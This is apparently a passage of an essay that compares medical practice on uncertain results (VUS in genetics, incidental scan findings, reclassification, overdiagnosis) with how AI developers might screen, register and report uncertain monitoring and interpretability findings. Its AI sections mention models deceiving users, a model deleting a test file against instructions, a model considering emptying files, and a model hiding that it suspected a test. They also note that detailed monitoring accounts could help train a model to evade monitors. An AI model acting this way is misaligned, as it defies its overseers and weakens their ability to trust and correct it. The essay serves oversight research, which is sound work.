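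The list contains 84 genes, including BRCA1. Laboratories should report only pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants in them, and never a VUS. A gene also has to cause a serious disease that doctors can prevent or make much less harmful with an established treatment. The working group's recent decisions show how it applies this test:

- It added CYP27A1. Faults in both copies of this gene cause progressive neurological damage, which early treatment can prevent.
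- It rejected RUNX1. In a long-running study, 62 per cent of families with faults in this gene had blood cancers, but there is little evidence that regular blood counts help, and nobody has measured the risk in people tested without symptoms.
- It postponed a decision on ADA2. Drugs can prevent the strokes that faults in this gene cause, but healthy people would have to take them for life, and nobody knows how many of them would otherwise fall ill.
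- It rejected GCK, which causes a mild rise in blood sugar that needs no treatment. The nomination aimed to spare people unnecessary diabetes drugs, but the list generally leaves out genes whose only use is to help patients avoid a treatment.

The ADA2 decision is the most cautious, because the treatment works. The missing information is the gene's penetrance, the share of people with the faulty gene who develop the disease. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in people with no symptoms or family history, penetrance is probably lower than published estimates. Most inherited conditions have no unbiased penetrance figures.

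Reporting likely pathogenic variants is harder to defend, because with a prior probability of harm of 1 per cent, a variant that barely reaches six points is more likely to be harmless than harmful.

People disagree about whether patients should be able to decline secondary findings. The argument against a choice is that the list contains only serious conditions that doctors can do something about. People who decline in advance do not know what they are giving up, and their relatives may have the same variant. On the other hand, the patient came for a different reason and may not want to live with knowing about a risk that may never lead to illness. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, families can decide whether the laboratory looks for secondary findings and reports them (CHOP, 2022).

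It makes sense to ask patients before the analysis whether they want unsought results. If they decline, the laboratory doesn't look, so it never has to conceal a dangerous variant. Parents who decline for a child are in a harder position, because the child may want the information later.

The case for letting patients decline a VUS is weaker when they have symptoms, because the VUS may turn out to be the cause. Most respondents to the survey opposed giving patients this choice. Mighton and colleagues allow it only as a rare exception, partly because offering it would require extensive counselling and customised tests.

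### Incidental findings on scans

Radiologists cannot avoid incidental findings so easily, because a scan of the chest also shows the organs around the lungs. *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues, 2018) combined 20 earlier reviews covering 240 studies and about 627,000 patients. Incidental findings appeared in 45 per cent of patients who had a chest CT, 34 per cent who had a heart MRI, 22 per cent who had a brain or spine MRI, and only 2 per cent who had a whole-body PET scan.

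The chance that a finding was cancer depended heavily on the organ.

| Organ | Share of incidental findings that were cancer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 42% | 31% to 54% |
| Ovary | 28% | 11% to 48% |
| Thyroid | 28% | 20% to 37% |
| Colon | 17% | 12% to 21% |
| Prostate | 11% | 1% to 28% |
| Parotid (a salivary gland) | 5% | 2% to 10% |
| Brain, adrenal gland | Close to 0% | Upper limit 0.5% or less |

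These figures are uncertain. Results varied widely between the underlying studies, and only the adrenal estimate met the researchers' standards for both consistency and amount of evidence. The figures for the colon, prostate and parotid include patients who already had cancer. For the thyroid, adding such patients gave a larger sample and lowered the estimate from 28 to 19 per cent. Still, these problems can't explain the large gap between breast and adrenal findings, so a single reporting rule for all organs would make little sense.

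Incidental findings also lead to follow-up far more often than they turn out to be cancer. In one of the reviews that O'Sullivan and colleagues used, 917 findings on chest CT needed further investigation and 19 were definitely cancer, a ratio of about 48 to 1.

Newer studies of people without symptoms show a similar imbalance. Private companies now sell whole-body MRI scans to healthy customers. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (Kierans, Hentel and colleagues, 2026) reports that these scans detect cancer in 1 to 2 per cent of people, while 78 to 97 per cent have a reportable finding. In the most recent review it cites, 2 to 22 per cent of people had a biopsy, depending on the study. There are no data on whether the scans help people live longer.

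A grading system can reduce the number of worrying results. *Applying ONCO-RADS to whole-body MRI cancer screening in a retrospective cohort* used a five-category scale to grade whole-body MRI scans of 2,064 people without symptoms. Of these people, 2.1 per cent had a finding in one of the two suspicious categories and 1.2 per cent had confirmed cancer. However, radiologists do not always follow such systems. In *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population*, 47 per cent of 229 people had a finding. Among the findings that official guidelines covered, the radiologists recommended follow-up in 14 cases, while the guidelines recommended it in only nine.

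Another approach is to decide in advance which findings patients need to hear about. *Incidental findings on prostate MRI in a population-based screening setting* covers 1,202 Swedish men and sorts findings by colour. Red means a suspected cancer outside the prostate, yellow means another finding that probably matters, and green means a finding the man doesn't need to be told about. Radiologists had recorded incidental findings in 119 men, but 104 of them had only green findings, mostly hernias and small pouches in the bowel wall. Under this scheme, only the other 15 men would have heard about their findings.

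### Cascades, and findings that nobody follows up

An incidental finding can set off a cascade of further calls, appointments, tests and treatments. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 American internists for *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*. Almost all had seen cascades, and 77 per cent had seen one lead to an invasive test.

About 91 per cent of the doctors had seen a cascade reveal something important that they could act on, and 59 per cent had seen one reveal cancer. But 31 per cent saw a cascade with no such result at least once a month, while only 15 per cent saw a useful one that often. About 87 per cent said that cascades had harmed their patients, most often through anxiety, the burden of treatment or expense. Physical harm was less common, at 16 per cent.

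These are doctors' recollections, so they don't show what share of patients come to harm, but the doctors' accounts of their most recent cascade help explain why cascades happen. A third said that the original test may not have been appropriate. Among those who investigated further, 59 per cent did so because the finding seemed important, 44 per cent because it was local custom and 31 per cent because they feared a lawsuit. More than half knew of no guideline for the situation. The most popular remedy, which two-thirds supported, was for the test report to include evidence-based advice on what to do next.

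The UK Biobank, a large health research project, compared two ways of looking for incidental findings in the research scans of 1,000 healthy volunteers. *A Just Standard* describes the results.

| | A radiologist reads every scan | Radiographers flag scans for a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| People with a potentially serious finding after the radiologist's review | 179 | 18 |
| Serious diagnosis after follow-up | 21 | 5 |
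| False positives | 158 | 13 |
| Share of findings that proved serious | 12% | 28% |

Flagging missed 16 of the 21 serious diagnoses but spared 145 people a false alarm. It is not obvious which method is better, because finding a serious condition early doesn't always help. Many volunteers reported effects on their emotions, finances or work, and most of them turned out to have nothing serious.

Too little follow-up is also a danger. The review *Diagnosis of cancer in the Emergency Department* cites a study of 480 patients with incidental findings. Only 27 per cent of their discharge summaries mentioned the finding, recorded tests in hospital or noted a referral. A radiologist's clear description of an abnormality is of little use if no doctor takes responsibility for following it up.

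### What clinicians do with a VUS

Doctors often act on a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), despite guidance from bodies such as the NHS Genomics Education Programme that it should not change a patient's care. In 2026, Ayappa and colleagues published a systematic review, *How Variants of Uncertain Significance Impact Clinical Decisions*. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education company, 67 per cent of the 45 studies reported that a VUS had influenced care.

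The 67 per cent is a share of studies, not of VUS results, although the summary at one point describes it as the share of results that doctors acted on. A study in which one patient in a hundred had extra treatment could count as much as one in which most did. "Influenced care" may also include reasonable steps, such as testing relatives to learn more about the variant.

The review is more useful on how doctors misread the result. Some treated a VUS as benign, some as a weak positive, and some as fully pathogenic. A VUS affected care more often outside cancer medicine and in decisions based on screening. This would mean that doctors act most readily where the prior probability is lowest and the evidence is therefore weakest.

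Research on hereditary cancer is more reassuring. It does not suggest that many people with a VUS receive inappropriate care, so the small study in which half the patients had risk-reducing surgery looks unusual. But a VUS can affect people even if their treatment stays the same. Gould, Walker and colleagues (2022) note in *Experiences of individuals with a variant of uncertain significance on genetic testing* that a VUS can harm emotional wellbeing and is difficult for doctors without genetics training to handle.

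### Screening and symptomatic testing of AI models

The reason for a test matters in the same way for language models. Routine scanning of transcripts, as in Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview during training, is screening. Examining a model's activations after it has deleted a database is symptomatic testing. Anthropic's investigation of Opus 5 was closer to symptomatic testing because it started from suspicious behaviour. If a researcher studying how a model plans rhymes noticed an active "deception" feature, that would be an incidental finding.

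The earlier example of rare deception, scaled up to 100,000 transcripts, gives 1,000 flags, only 10 of which are correct. Now suppose the developer confirms that a model deceived a user and examines 100 transcripts of the same task, 20 of which contain deception. The table shows both cases, using invented numbers.

| | Screening | After an incident, similar false-alarm rate | After an incident, 20% false-alarm rate |
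|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts examined | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Containing deception, all flagged | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms | 990 | 1 | 16 |
| Probability that a flag is correct | 1% | 95% | 56% |

The last column is probably more realistic than the one before it, because honest transcripts of the same task will resemble the deceptive ones. Even in that column, a flag is 56 times as likely to be correct as in screening.

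Screening can still be worthwhile if a flag leads to another test instead of an accusation. If the second test kept 90 per cent of the real cases and cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms, nine real cases and about 50 false alarms would remain. The probability that a flag is real would rise from 1 to 15 per cent, and staff could read about 59 transcripts instead of 1,000. These figures assume that the two tests make different mistakes. An activation verbalizer would probably share more of the first test's mistakes than a test of behaviour would, and so clear fewer false alarms.

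The genetic rules suggest that developers should record a single flag from routine scanning in an internal log and run a second test, rather than report that the model may be deceptive. After an incident, an uncertain finding belongs in the report if it could help explain what happened. For example, when Mythos Preview deleted a test file against instructions, the verbalizer's descriptions of a grader were relevant even though nobody had shown that what they described influenced the deletion. An active feature for an unrelated topic in the same transcript could go in an appendix.

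Choosing the features in advance is especially important after an incident, because someone who searches a whole dictionary will almost certainly find a few features that look suspicious. Broad gene panels cause the same problem when they return variants that have little to do with the patient's illness.

Some uncertain screening results deserve faster reporting, as VUS-high variants do. If a feature for sabotage were repeatedly active in a model about to gain control of important systems, the people deciding whether to give it that control should know before the tests were complete. The evidence would be no stronger than for another model, but the decision could be hard to reverse.

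### Who should be told

The safety team should receive every finding, including those that reviewers have dismissed. Without the dismissed cases, the team can't calculate how often the monitor is wrong. Each open finding also needs a named person and a date for the next check, or it may be lost, like the scan results missing from discharge summaries.

An outside evaluator should see uncertain findings that are relevant to an incident or a decision to release the model. The evaluator needs the transcripts and original readings, not only the developer's summary, because the developer often benefits from an innocent explanation. Evaluators could also use readings from a model's activations to investigate questions that its behaviour doesn't answer, such as how often Opus 5 suspected a test without mentioning it.

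Whether to tell a regulator depends on what the regulator can do with the information. If a finding could affect whether a model should remain in use, waiting for certainty may mean reporting too late. But a regulator without interpretability specialists, like a doctor without genetics training, may treat an uncertain result as a weak positive or dismiss it. The developer should therefore state the rival explanations, a rough probability if it can defend one, and which test would help decide between them. Mighton and colleagues similarly say that patients can handle a wider range of results when they have expert support.

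Deciding whether to report an uncertain finding to the public is the most difficult case. Publishing it can help explain it, since researchers elsewhere may have seen the same pattern in another model and may know its cause. Geneticists share variants through ClinVar for this reason. People who use a model or could be harmed by its mistakes also have an interest in knowing what its developer is unsure about. And if a developer publishes only the findings it has resolved, outsiders will think it understands its models better than it does.

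One argument against reporting an ambiguous finding is that readers will take its label literally. If a report says that a feature labelled "guilt" was active for reasons nobody has established, readers will take it to mean that the model felt guilty and acted anyway, because that story is simpler. Public alarm could then push a developer into retraining or withdrawing the model before anyone has checked the finding, much as fear of lawsuits pushes doctors into ordering unnecessary tests. Developers might also look inside their models less often if every ambiguous result brought bad publicity. A detailed account of the monitoring could also help someone train a model to evade it.

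These are good reasons to delay publishing individual screening flags, most of which will be false alarms, but weaker reasons to withhold the overall results. A developer could publish how many transcripts it scanned, how many it flagged, and how many of those it cleared, confirmed or left unresolved, without revealing which features it monitors. It could also include a few unresolved examples, with both the innocent and the worrying explanation for each.

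A developer can also use the fear that a finding will be misunderstood as an excuse to hide bad news. To guard against this, it should apply the same standard to reassuring and troubling findings. If it publishes an uncertain reading that suggests a model acted in good faith, it has no good reason to withhold an equally uncertain one that suggests the opposite.

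## How and how often uncertain results are reclassified

A laboratory that reports a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) may later reclassify it as harmless or disease-causing because of new evidence or new classification rules. But somebody has to look at the variant again and tell the patient, which often doesn't happen.

### What moves a variant

Much of the useful evidence comes from testing the patient's parents and other relatives. A laboratory can also check the patient's RNA, the copy of the gene that a cell reads to make a protein, to see whether the variant disrupts it. Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to name in their reports the tests most likely to change the variant's category, and to ask doctors to send back the results.

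Family studies take time, and many families are too small for them. Some laboratories now test many variants of a gene in one experiment, which can produce evidence about a variant before any doctor has seen it in a patient. Such evidence is badly needed because, according to *Combining multiplexed functional data to improve variant classification*, more than 90 per cent of the rare variants in ClinVar that change a single building block of a protein are uncertain.

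Larger population databases mostly move variants towards benign. A variant that is absent from the first 10,000 people in a database but appears in 50 of the next 500,000 may be too common to cause a very rare disease. A database of healthy people offers much weaker evidence that a variant causes disease, because showing that requires people who are ill. This may help explain why 75 to 95 per cent of reclassified VUS move towards benign, as Mighton and colleagues report.

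Two laboratories that have each seen a variant in one patient may be able to classify it by combining their evidence, even if neither could alone. They can do this through ClinVar if they submit their evidence as well as their classifications. ClinGen's expert panels also write detailed rules for particular genes and publish their own classifications in ClinVar. When the rules change, a variant can be reclassified without any new evidence about it.

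### How often variants change category

The most detailed figures come from *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS by evidence* (Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues, 2024), which compared the first and latest classifications of 151,368 variants at four American laboratories, mostly between 2016 and 2023. Only 3.3 per cent had changed category or VUS subclass. Changes towards benign were 4.3 times as common as changes towards pathogenic.

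The table shows the variants that began as uncertain and then moved. The last two columns count those that left the uncertain category altogether.

| Starting subclass | Moved towards benign | Moved towards pathogenic | Became likely benign or benign | Became likely pathogenic or pathogenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUS-high | 302 | 217 | 2 | 217 |
| VUS-mid | 1,902 | 316 | 405 | 83 |
| VUS-low | 804 | 89 | 804 | 0 |

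VUS-high variants changed most often, at 10.2 per cent. All 217 upward moves reached likely pathogenic or pathogenic, but 300 of the 302 downward moves, towards benign, left the variant uncertain, usually as VUS-mid. As a result, 99 per cent of the VUS-high variants that left the uncertain category became likely pathogenic or pathogenic, compared with 17 per cent for VUS-mid.

No VUS-low variant became likely pathogenic or pathogenic for a single-gene disease. Other surprises were rare. For example, one laboratory assessed a variant for an inherited form of diabetes and later considered it a likely risk factor for type 2 diabetes. One of the four laboratories already leaves VUS-low variants out of its hereditary cancer reports unless a doctor asks for them.

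Bennett and colleagues counted 96.7 per cent of variants as unchanged, but this included variants that a laboratory had evaluated only once. At the two laboratories with full histories, the vast majority had been evaluated only once, so "unchanged" usually meant that nobody had looked again. Among variants that these laboratories evaluated at least twice, 12 per cent changed at one and 25 per cent at the other.

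Even those rates may not apply to the remaining variants, because a laboratory is more likely to re-evaluate a variant when a new patient or new evidence turns up. The result for VUS-low has the same limitation, since a variant that nobody re-examined could not have been upgraded.

Reclassification rates also depend on which variants researchers count. In a study of genetic tests from 1.45 million people, laboratory staff reclassified 6 per cent of all unique variants, according to CancerNetwork's *Why cancer gene variants are frequently reclassified*. CLN Stat's *The Case for Reanalyzing Variant Calls* reports nearly 25 per cent for the same study because it counts only variants first classified as uncertain.

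### When most variants move up

*Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* reported very different results. Researchers at a hospital in Seoul re-examined all 72 uncertain variants they had found in the FBN1 gene among 927 patients with suspected Marfan syndrome. The syndrome can weaken the aorta and dislocate the lens of the eye.

After the review, 25 of 32 VUS-high variants (78.1 per cent) became likely pathogenic or pathogenic, as did 15 of 25 VUS-mid variants (60 per cent) and one of ten VUS-low variants. In the four-laboratory study, only about 4 per cent of VUS-high variants were upgraded.

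The results differ partly because the Seoul researchers re-examined every variant. Their patients also had a high prior probability of a disease-causing variant. Among people who meet the full diagnostic criteria for Marfan syndrome, 91 to 93 per cent have a disease-causing variant in FBN1. Patients who take a broad cancer panel do not have a condition so strongly linked to a single gene.

The researchers upgraded 29 of the 72 variants, or 40 per cent, when they applied new, detailed rules for FBN1. Adding new guidance on how much a patient's symptoms should count raised the total to 45, or 62.5 per cent.

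One patient was a woman with a widened aorta and dislocated lenses in both eyes. Under the earlier FBN1 rules, her variant scored 3 points: 1 for rarity, 1 for the type of change and 1 for her symptoms. That total meant a 50 per cent probability that the variant causes disease. Under the new guidance, her symptoms counted for 5 points because they are such strong evidence that FBN1 is involved. The total rose to 7 and the probability to 95 per cent, without any new experiment on the variant.

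Giving symptoms this much weight is reasonable if nothing else could have caused them. The only VUS-low variant that moved up was found in a woman who met the Marfan criteria but also had Turner syndrome, in which some or all cells lack a complete second sex chromosome. The researchers thought Turner syndrome was the more likely cause of her heart problems, so this upgrade may be wrong. When they gave the extra points only for highly specific symptoms, the share of all variants that moved up fell from 62.5 to 52.8 per cent.

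Upgrades also outnumbered downgrades in *Reclassifying variations of unknown significance in diseases affecting Saudi Arabia's population*. The researchers upgraded 65 of 194 uncertain variants from a hospital in Riyadh, downgraded 39 and left 90 as uncertain. They relied partly on computer predictions, so some of the upgrades may later be reversed. Still, the two hospital studies show that doctors can't assume an uncertain variant is harmless just because most reclassified variants elsewhere were.

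### Waiting times and gaps between populations

Pleasant, Boggan and colleagues (2025), in *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, followed 932 people at two centres in Michigan who had a total of 1,032 VUS in genes linked to breast cancer. By the end of 2023, laboratories had reclassified 20 per cent of these VUS, and 92 per cent of the changes were towards benign.

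The results that were reclassified took an average of 2.8 years to change. The other 80 per cent were still uncertain, some after as long as ten years, so the typical wait is longer than 2.8 years.

Laboratories reclassified 19 per cent of results for White participants, 23 per cent for Black participants and 27 per cent for Asian participants. The differences were not statistically significant, but only 56 of the results were from Asian participants, too few to rule out a substantial difference. Pleasant and colleagues note that the evidence behind reclassification still comes largely from people of European ancestry.

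The gap in how many people receive an uncertain result is better established. In the Michigan study, 14.6 per cent of both Black and Asian participants had more than one VUS, compared with 8.4 per cent of White participants. A harmless variant that is common in one population may look rare in a database that includes few people from it. Fewer clinical studies cover these populations, so laboratories also have less evidence about which variants cause disease.

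Better data would also have to record ancestry more precisely. Farooqi, Ricker and colleagues (2026) note in *Ancestry-informative markers and variants of uncertain significance on hereditary cancer panels* that self-reported race or ethnicity is an imperfect guide to genetic ancestry.

### Who has to tell the patient

According to the ACMG, the laboratory, the doctor and the patient share responsibility for making sure the patient learns of a changed result. The laboratory tells the doctor about an important change, the doctor makes a reasonable effort to reach the patient, and the patient keeps their contact details and medical information up to date.

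The guidance on reinterpretation is professional rather than legal. *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* (Sentell and Zawati, 2025) found no law that explicitly requires routine reinterpretation, and no court that had held anyone liable for failing to do it. The paper describes an American lawsuit over a child who died after a laboratory misclassified a variant that it later called pathogenic. The plaintiff argued that a correct result could have led to different treatment. The court ruled for the laboratory because there was too little evidence that the error had caused the death.

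The European guidelines cited in *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services* do not require laboratories to reanalyse old data systematically. But if a laboratory reclassifies a variant, it must find the patients who may be affected, issue new reports and contact their doctors. This keeps patients from relying on the old result after the laboratory has corrected its own records.

Some ethicists want laboratories to go further, arguing that ordering a genetic test creates a continuing duty to reinterpret the result and that patients are abandoned if nobody does. Others reply that laboratories lack the resources to review every VUS and should concentrate on variants they have called pathogenic, especially where a false positive is likely. In a survey that Sentell and Zawati cite, 59 per cent of clinicians thought laboratories should initiate reinterpretation, but only 39 per cent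 of laboratory directors agreed.

For laboratories that cannot update every report, Mighton and colleagues suggest an order of priority:

1. A variant moves out of a benign or pathogenic category, either to uncertain or to the opposite side. Doctors don't expect this, and patients may already have acted on the old result.
2. An uncertain variant becomes benign, likely benign, likely pathogenic or pathogenic.
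3. A variant moves only between "likely pathogenic" and "pathogenic", or between "likely benign" and "benign".

A move between VUS-low and VUS-high would probably come ahead of the changes in the last group.

### Why updates do not arrive

Clinics and laboratories can each wait for the other to act. Fortuno, Cops and colleagues examined 944 variants that Australian cancer clinics had recorded as uncertain (*Unrecognised actionability for breast cancer risk variants identified in a national-level review*, 2024). Almost a quarter already had a firm classification in ClinVar, either from an expert panel or from several laboratories that agreed.

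The researchers then applied current gene-specific rules to all 713 variants that had no such classification. In total, they found that 84 per cent of the 944 variants could leave the uncertain category, with 80 per cent moving towards benign and 4 per cent towards pathogenic. The laboratories had not yet confirmed these changes, but the laboratories also held private evidence that might have resolved more variants.

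Fortuno and colleagues surveyed clinics and laboratories to find out why the records were out of date. Eight of nine clinic representatives said they had not known about reclassifications. Only two of six laboratories reviewed uncertain variants regularly, and the most common reason for a review was a request from a clinic. All six laboratories blamed a lack of resources. Expert panels cannot do the reviews instead because they lack the capacity to review variants on a large scale.

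Laboratories sometimes update a classification in ClinVar, a public database, without telling the patient or the doctor. Brotman Baty Institute's *Imprecision Medicine* describes a study of 5,158 patients at two American clinics that found 26 such cases. At least 1.6 per cent of the classifications in the patients' records were out of date compared with ClinVar. This is far below the Australian figure, but it covers firm classifications as well as uncertain ones, and the comparison could not detect variants that nobody had reassessed.

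Even a doctor who learns that a result has been reclassified may not tell the patient. In *Attitudes toward uncertain results from prenatal exome sequencing*, a survey of prenatal care professionals, only 21.4 per cent said they would contact patients if a VUS was reclassified many years after the test.

*The impact of VUS reclassification on reproductive decision making* describes three children from the same egg donor who had the same VUS and the same serious disease, adrenoleukodystrophy. After one died at age five, the clinic notified the other two families, which led to treatment for those children. No central registry connected the cases.

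Regular reviews would catch some changes that nobody thinks to ask about. *Re-evaluation of variants of uncertain significance in patients with hereditary arrhythmogenic disorders*, a study of inherited heart rhythm problems, recommends a review at least every five years, although its researchers say they had too few patients to determine the best interval. Fortuno and colleagues propose a faster and cheaper improvement, which is to notify laboratories automatically when an expert panel reclassifies a variant in their records.

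### A register of internal findings

AI developers could keep a register of internal findings so that uncertain results aren't forgotten in old reports. The table shows what an entry for the emptied files might contain. The review date and decision-making arrangements are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | An early version of Mythos Preview, with the exact training checkpoint |
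| Source | Routine monitoring during training |
| Method | Sparse autoencoder feature, with the autoencoder version, layer and flagging threshold |
| Observation | The feature was active as the model considered emptying files that it had no tool to delete |
| Label | "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" |
| Rival readings | The model represented its action as breaking a restriction, or the feature responds to failure and damage more generally |
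| Evidence that would help decide | Repeat the task with explicit permission to empty the files. Continued activity would favour the second reading, and its absence the first |
| Status | Uncertain, examination incomplete |
| Last examined | Date, and number of examinations so far |
| Next review | In three months, or at the next major checkpoint if that comes sooner |
| Who decides | A named researcher who did not train the model |
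| Who needs updates | Everyone who used the finding in a decision about training or release |

The observation and the label have separate fields because the label is an inference. If researchers later rename the feature, the observation will still be correct. The date of the last examination matters for the same reason as in the four-laboratory study. A developer who reports that most findings have not changed should also report how many have been re-examined.

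An entry should come up for review on its scheduled date, or earlier after events such as a relevant experiment, the development of a better measurement tool, or an incident in which the model behaves as one of the readings predicted. Giving the model access to more important systems should also trigger a review, because the harm would be greater if the worrying reading were correct.

A revised feature label should trigger the widest review. If researchers discover that the "guilt" feature also responds to embarrassment, they will need to revisit every finding that relied on the old label, including the reassuring ones. The register should therefore be searchable by feature, just as a laboratory must be able to find every patient with a particular variant.

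Developers also change how they measure models. Anthropic counted single turns when it measured test awareness in Mythos Preview, but later scored whole transcripts from 1 to 10. If a developer keeps the original transcripts and activations, it can apply a new scale to old findings, as the Seoul researchers did with their variants. Otherwise, it may mistake a change in scoring for a change in the model.

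The ACMG's order of priority would work well for notifications. An update would be most urgent when a finding the developer had dismissed as harmless becomes uncertain again, because people may have relied on the dismissal when they released the model. A small change in confidence about a finding that is still uncertain could wait for the next regular report.

Most reclassified genetic variants turn out to be harmless, but developers should not assume that most of their uncertain findings about AI models will too. Findings from routine scanning will probably turn out to be harmless more often than findings from an investigation into misconduct, because a problem was less likely to begin with. Developers should require equally strong evidence for dismissing a finding and for confirming one.

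Researchers could also use the register to find gaps like those between populations in genetics. A monitoring threshold set using mostly English coding transcripts may work less well for other languages and tasks. Recording the language and task for each finding would show where uncertain results are most common.

The hardest problem is that a developer may replace a model before anyone resolves a finding about it. A patient has the same variant for life, so an answer that takes three years is still useful. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, reported on Mythos 5.1 in September and released Mythos 5.2 in November. A finding about Mythos 5 could therefore be two versions out of date within five months.

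When a developer retires a model, it should mark any open findings as unresolved, not benign. If it keeps the weights (the numbers that determine how the model computes), researchers can still run the missing experiment. They can also repeat the original measurement on the new model and link the two entries. Nobody can follow up every finding, so this effort would be most worthwhile for those that could involve serious harm.

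Even if the feature is not active in the new model, the original finding may have been a real problem, because further training can change what a feature does and a new autoencoder may fail to learn it. If the same pattern appears in several successive models, it is less likely to be a quirk of one training run. But if those models share training data and methods, the pattern may have the same harmless cause in each, so researchers should not count each recurrence as independent evidence of misconduct.

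## Overdiagnosis: real findings that would never cause harm

A test can find a real abnormality and label it correctly without helping the patient. If the abnormality would never have caused harm, doctors call its discovery overdiagnosis. More sensitive tests tend to make the problem worse.

### What counts as overdiagnosis

*How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* (Brodersen, 2017) defines overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of an abnormality or risk factor that would never cause symptoms, illness or death. A tumour may fit this definition because it will never grow, or because it grows so slowly that the person will die of something else first. According to *Screening and overdiagnosis*, the term originally covered only diseases that would be harmless in anyone. Under the broader definition, the same slow tumour could be an overdiagnosis in a woman of 85 but a danger to a woman of 50. Earlier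 detection creates more overdiagnosis because it leaves more time for the person to die of another cause.

The table compares overdiagnosis with three problems that people often confuse with it.

| Problem | Example | Would perfect detection of the disease prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A mammogram looks suspicious, but there is no cancer | Yes |
| Misclassification | A pathologist mistakes a harmless growth for cancer | Yes |
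| Overdiagnosis | A biopsy correctly identifies a cancer that would never have caused symptoms | No |
| Overtreatment | A patient has an operation that cannot help them | Not always |

Overtreatment often follows overdiagnosis, but Brodersen also uses "overtreatment" for treating a harmful disease with something that the best evidence shows doesn't work. Overdiagnosis can do harm even without treatment. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a review of earlier research, lists fear, stigma and trouble getting insurance among the effects of the diagnostic label itself.

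Standard measures of a test's accuracy do not reveal overdiagnosis. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014), in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, point out that researchers usually check whether a test can tell disease from no disease, but rarely whether it can identify the stages of disease that matter to patients.

### Why nobody can identify an overdiagnosed patient

Suppose a surgeon removes a small tumour and the patient is well 20 years later. The operation may have saved the patient's life, or the tumour may never have been dangerous. The two cases look identical, both at diagnosis and 20 years later. Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, calls this the core of the problem. A doctor could be sure the tumour was harmless only if the patient left it untreated and died of something else without ever having symptoms.

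Researchers can still estimate how common overdiagnosis is by comparing a screened group with a similar unscreened one. Screening finds cancers early, so the screened group has more diagnoses at first. If all those cancers would eventually have caused symptoms, the screened group should have fewer diagnoses later, and the two totals should meet. Any excess that remains after long follow-up is the estimate:

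overdiagnosed cases = total cases in the screened group − total cases in an unscreened group of the same size

### Why estimates for breast screening differ

*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* cites research suggesting that one in three breast cancers found by population screening is an overdiagnosis. Other researchers put the figure below 10 per cent. An invented example with two groups of 10,000 women shows how much of this gap can come from the method of counting.

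| | Screened | Unscreened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers during ten years of screening | 400 | 300 | +100 |
| Cancers in the next ten years, without screening | 260 | 320 | −60 |
| Total | 660 | 620 | +40 |

Suppose mammograms found 250 of the 400 cancers in the screened group, and the women noticed the rest themselves. A researcher who stops counting after ten years will report that 100 of the 250 screen-detected cancers, or 40 per cent, were overdiagnosed. After 20 years, the figure is 40 of 250, or 16 per cent. Those 40 cancers are 6 per cent of all 660 cancers in the group.

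The last two figures are both correct, but they apply to different groups of women. A woman whose mammogram has just led to a cancer diagnosis would want to know the 16 per cent, while one deciding whether to be screened would care more about her chance of being overdiagnosed at all, which is 40 in 10,000.

Researchers who favour high estimates argue that the later drop in diagnoses has been too small to balance the early rise. Those who favour low estimates reply that many studies stopped counting diagnoses too soon, or attributed a rise in cancer to screening when it had other causes. Randomised trials avoid the second mistake because both groups face the same background risk. But some trials offered the unscreened group a mammogram at the end, which led to overdiagnosis in that group too and hid part of the excess. Estimates are also higher when they include ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS),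 abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and researchers disagree about whether to count it.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

The evidence is much clearer for thyroid cancer. Between 1999 and 2009, the rate of diagnosis in South Korea rose from 6.3 to 47.5 per 100,000 people, according to Medical Xpress' *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea* (2016). Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (2014) that the rate in 2011 was 15 times that of 1993, while the death rate stayed stable. They attributed the rise to ultrasound screening of healthy people. Welch told The ASCO Post, in *South Korean study sparks warnings about the hazards of overscreening*, that the scans fit well with the country's general promotion of screening and that the resulting biopsies brought in money.

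A real epidemic should have raised deaths, and effective screening should have lowered them or at least made them rise more slowly than the disease spread. Welch argued, in a commentary that MinnPost (2014) quotes, that neither would leave the death rate perfectly flat. The two effects could have cancelled out, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they did so for two decades. Diagnoses also tracked the amount of screening, but deaths did not.

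Many of these patients had surgery. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 Koreans who had thyroid operations, of whom 11 per cent had hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that lowers blood calcium, and 2 per cent had a paralysed vocal cord. Most patients also need replacement hormones for life.

In 2014, a group of Korean doctors publicly discouraged ultrasound screening, and thyroid operations fell sharply. Ahn and Welch described the change in a follow-up paper, *South Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic": Turning the Tide* (2015). The fall supports their explanation that screening caused the apparent epidemic, since an epidemic with a physical cause such as radiation would not recede just because people stopped having scans. It was too early to tell whether skipping the scans was safe, because a slow cancer can take many years to kill.

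Overdiagnosis may not explain the whole rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a review of the causes of thyroid cancer, also considers obesity and environmental exposure. Still, it cites an estimate that in regions with well-funded health care, overdiagnosis accounts for almost half of cases in men and more than 80 per cent in women. Carter (2017), in *Overdiagnosis*, warns that a rise in diagnoses is not enough to prove overdiagnosis, and that researchers also need data on benefits and harms. South Korea's death rate and records of surgical complications provide such data.

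### Neuroblastoma in infants

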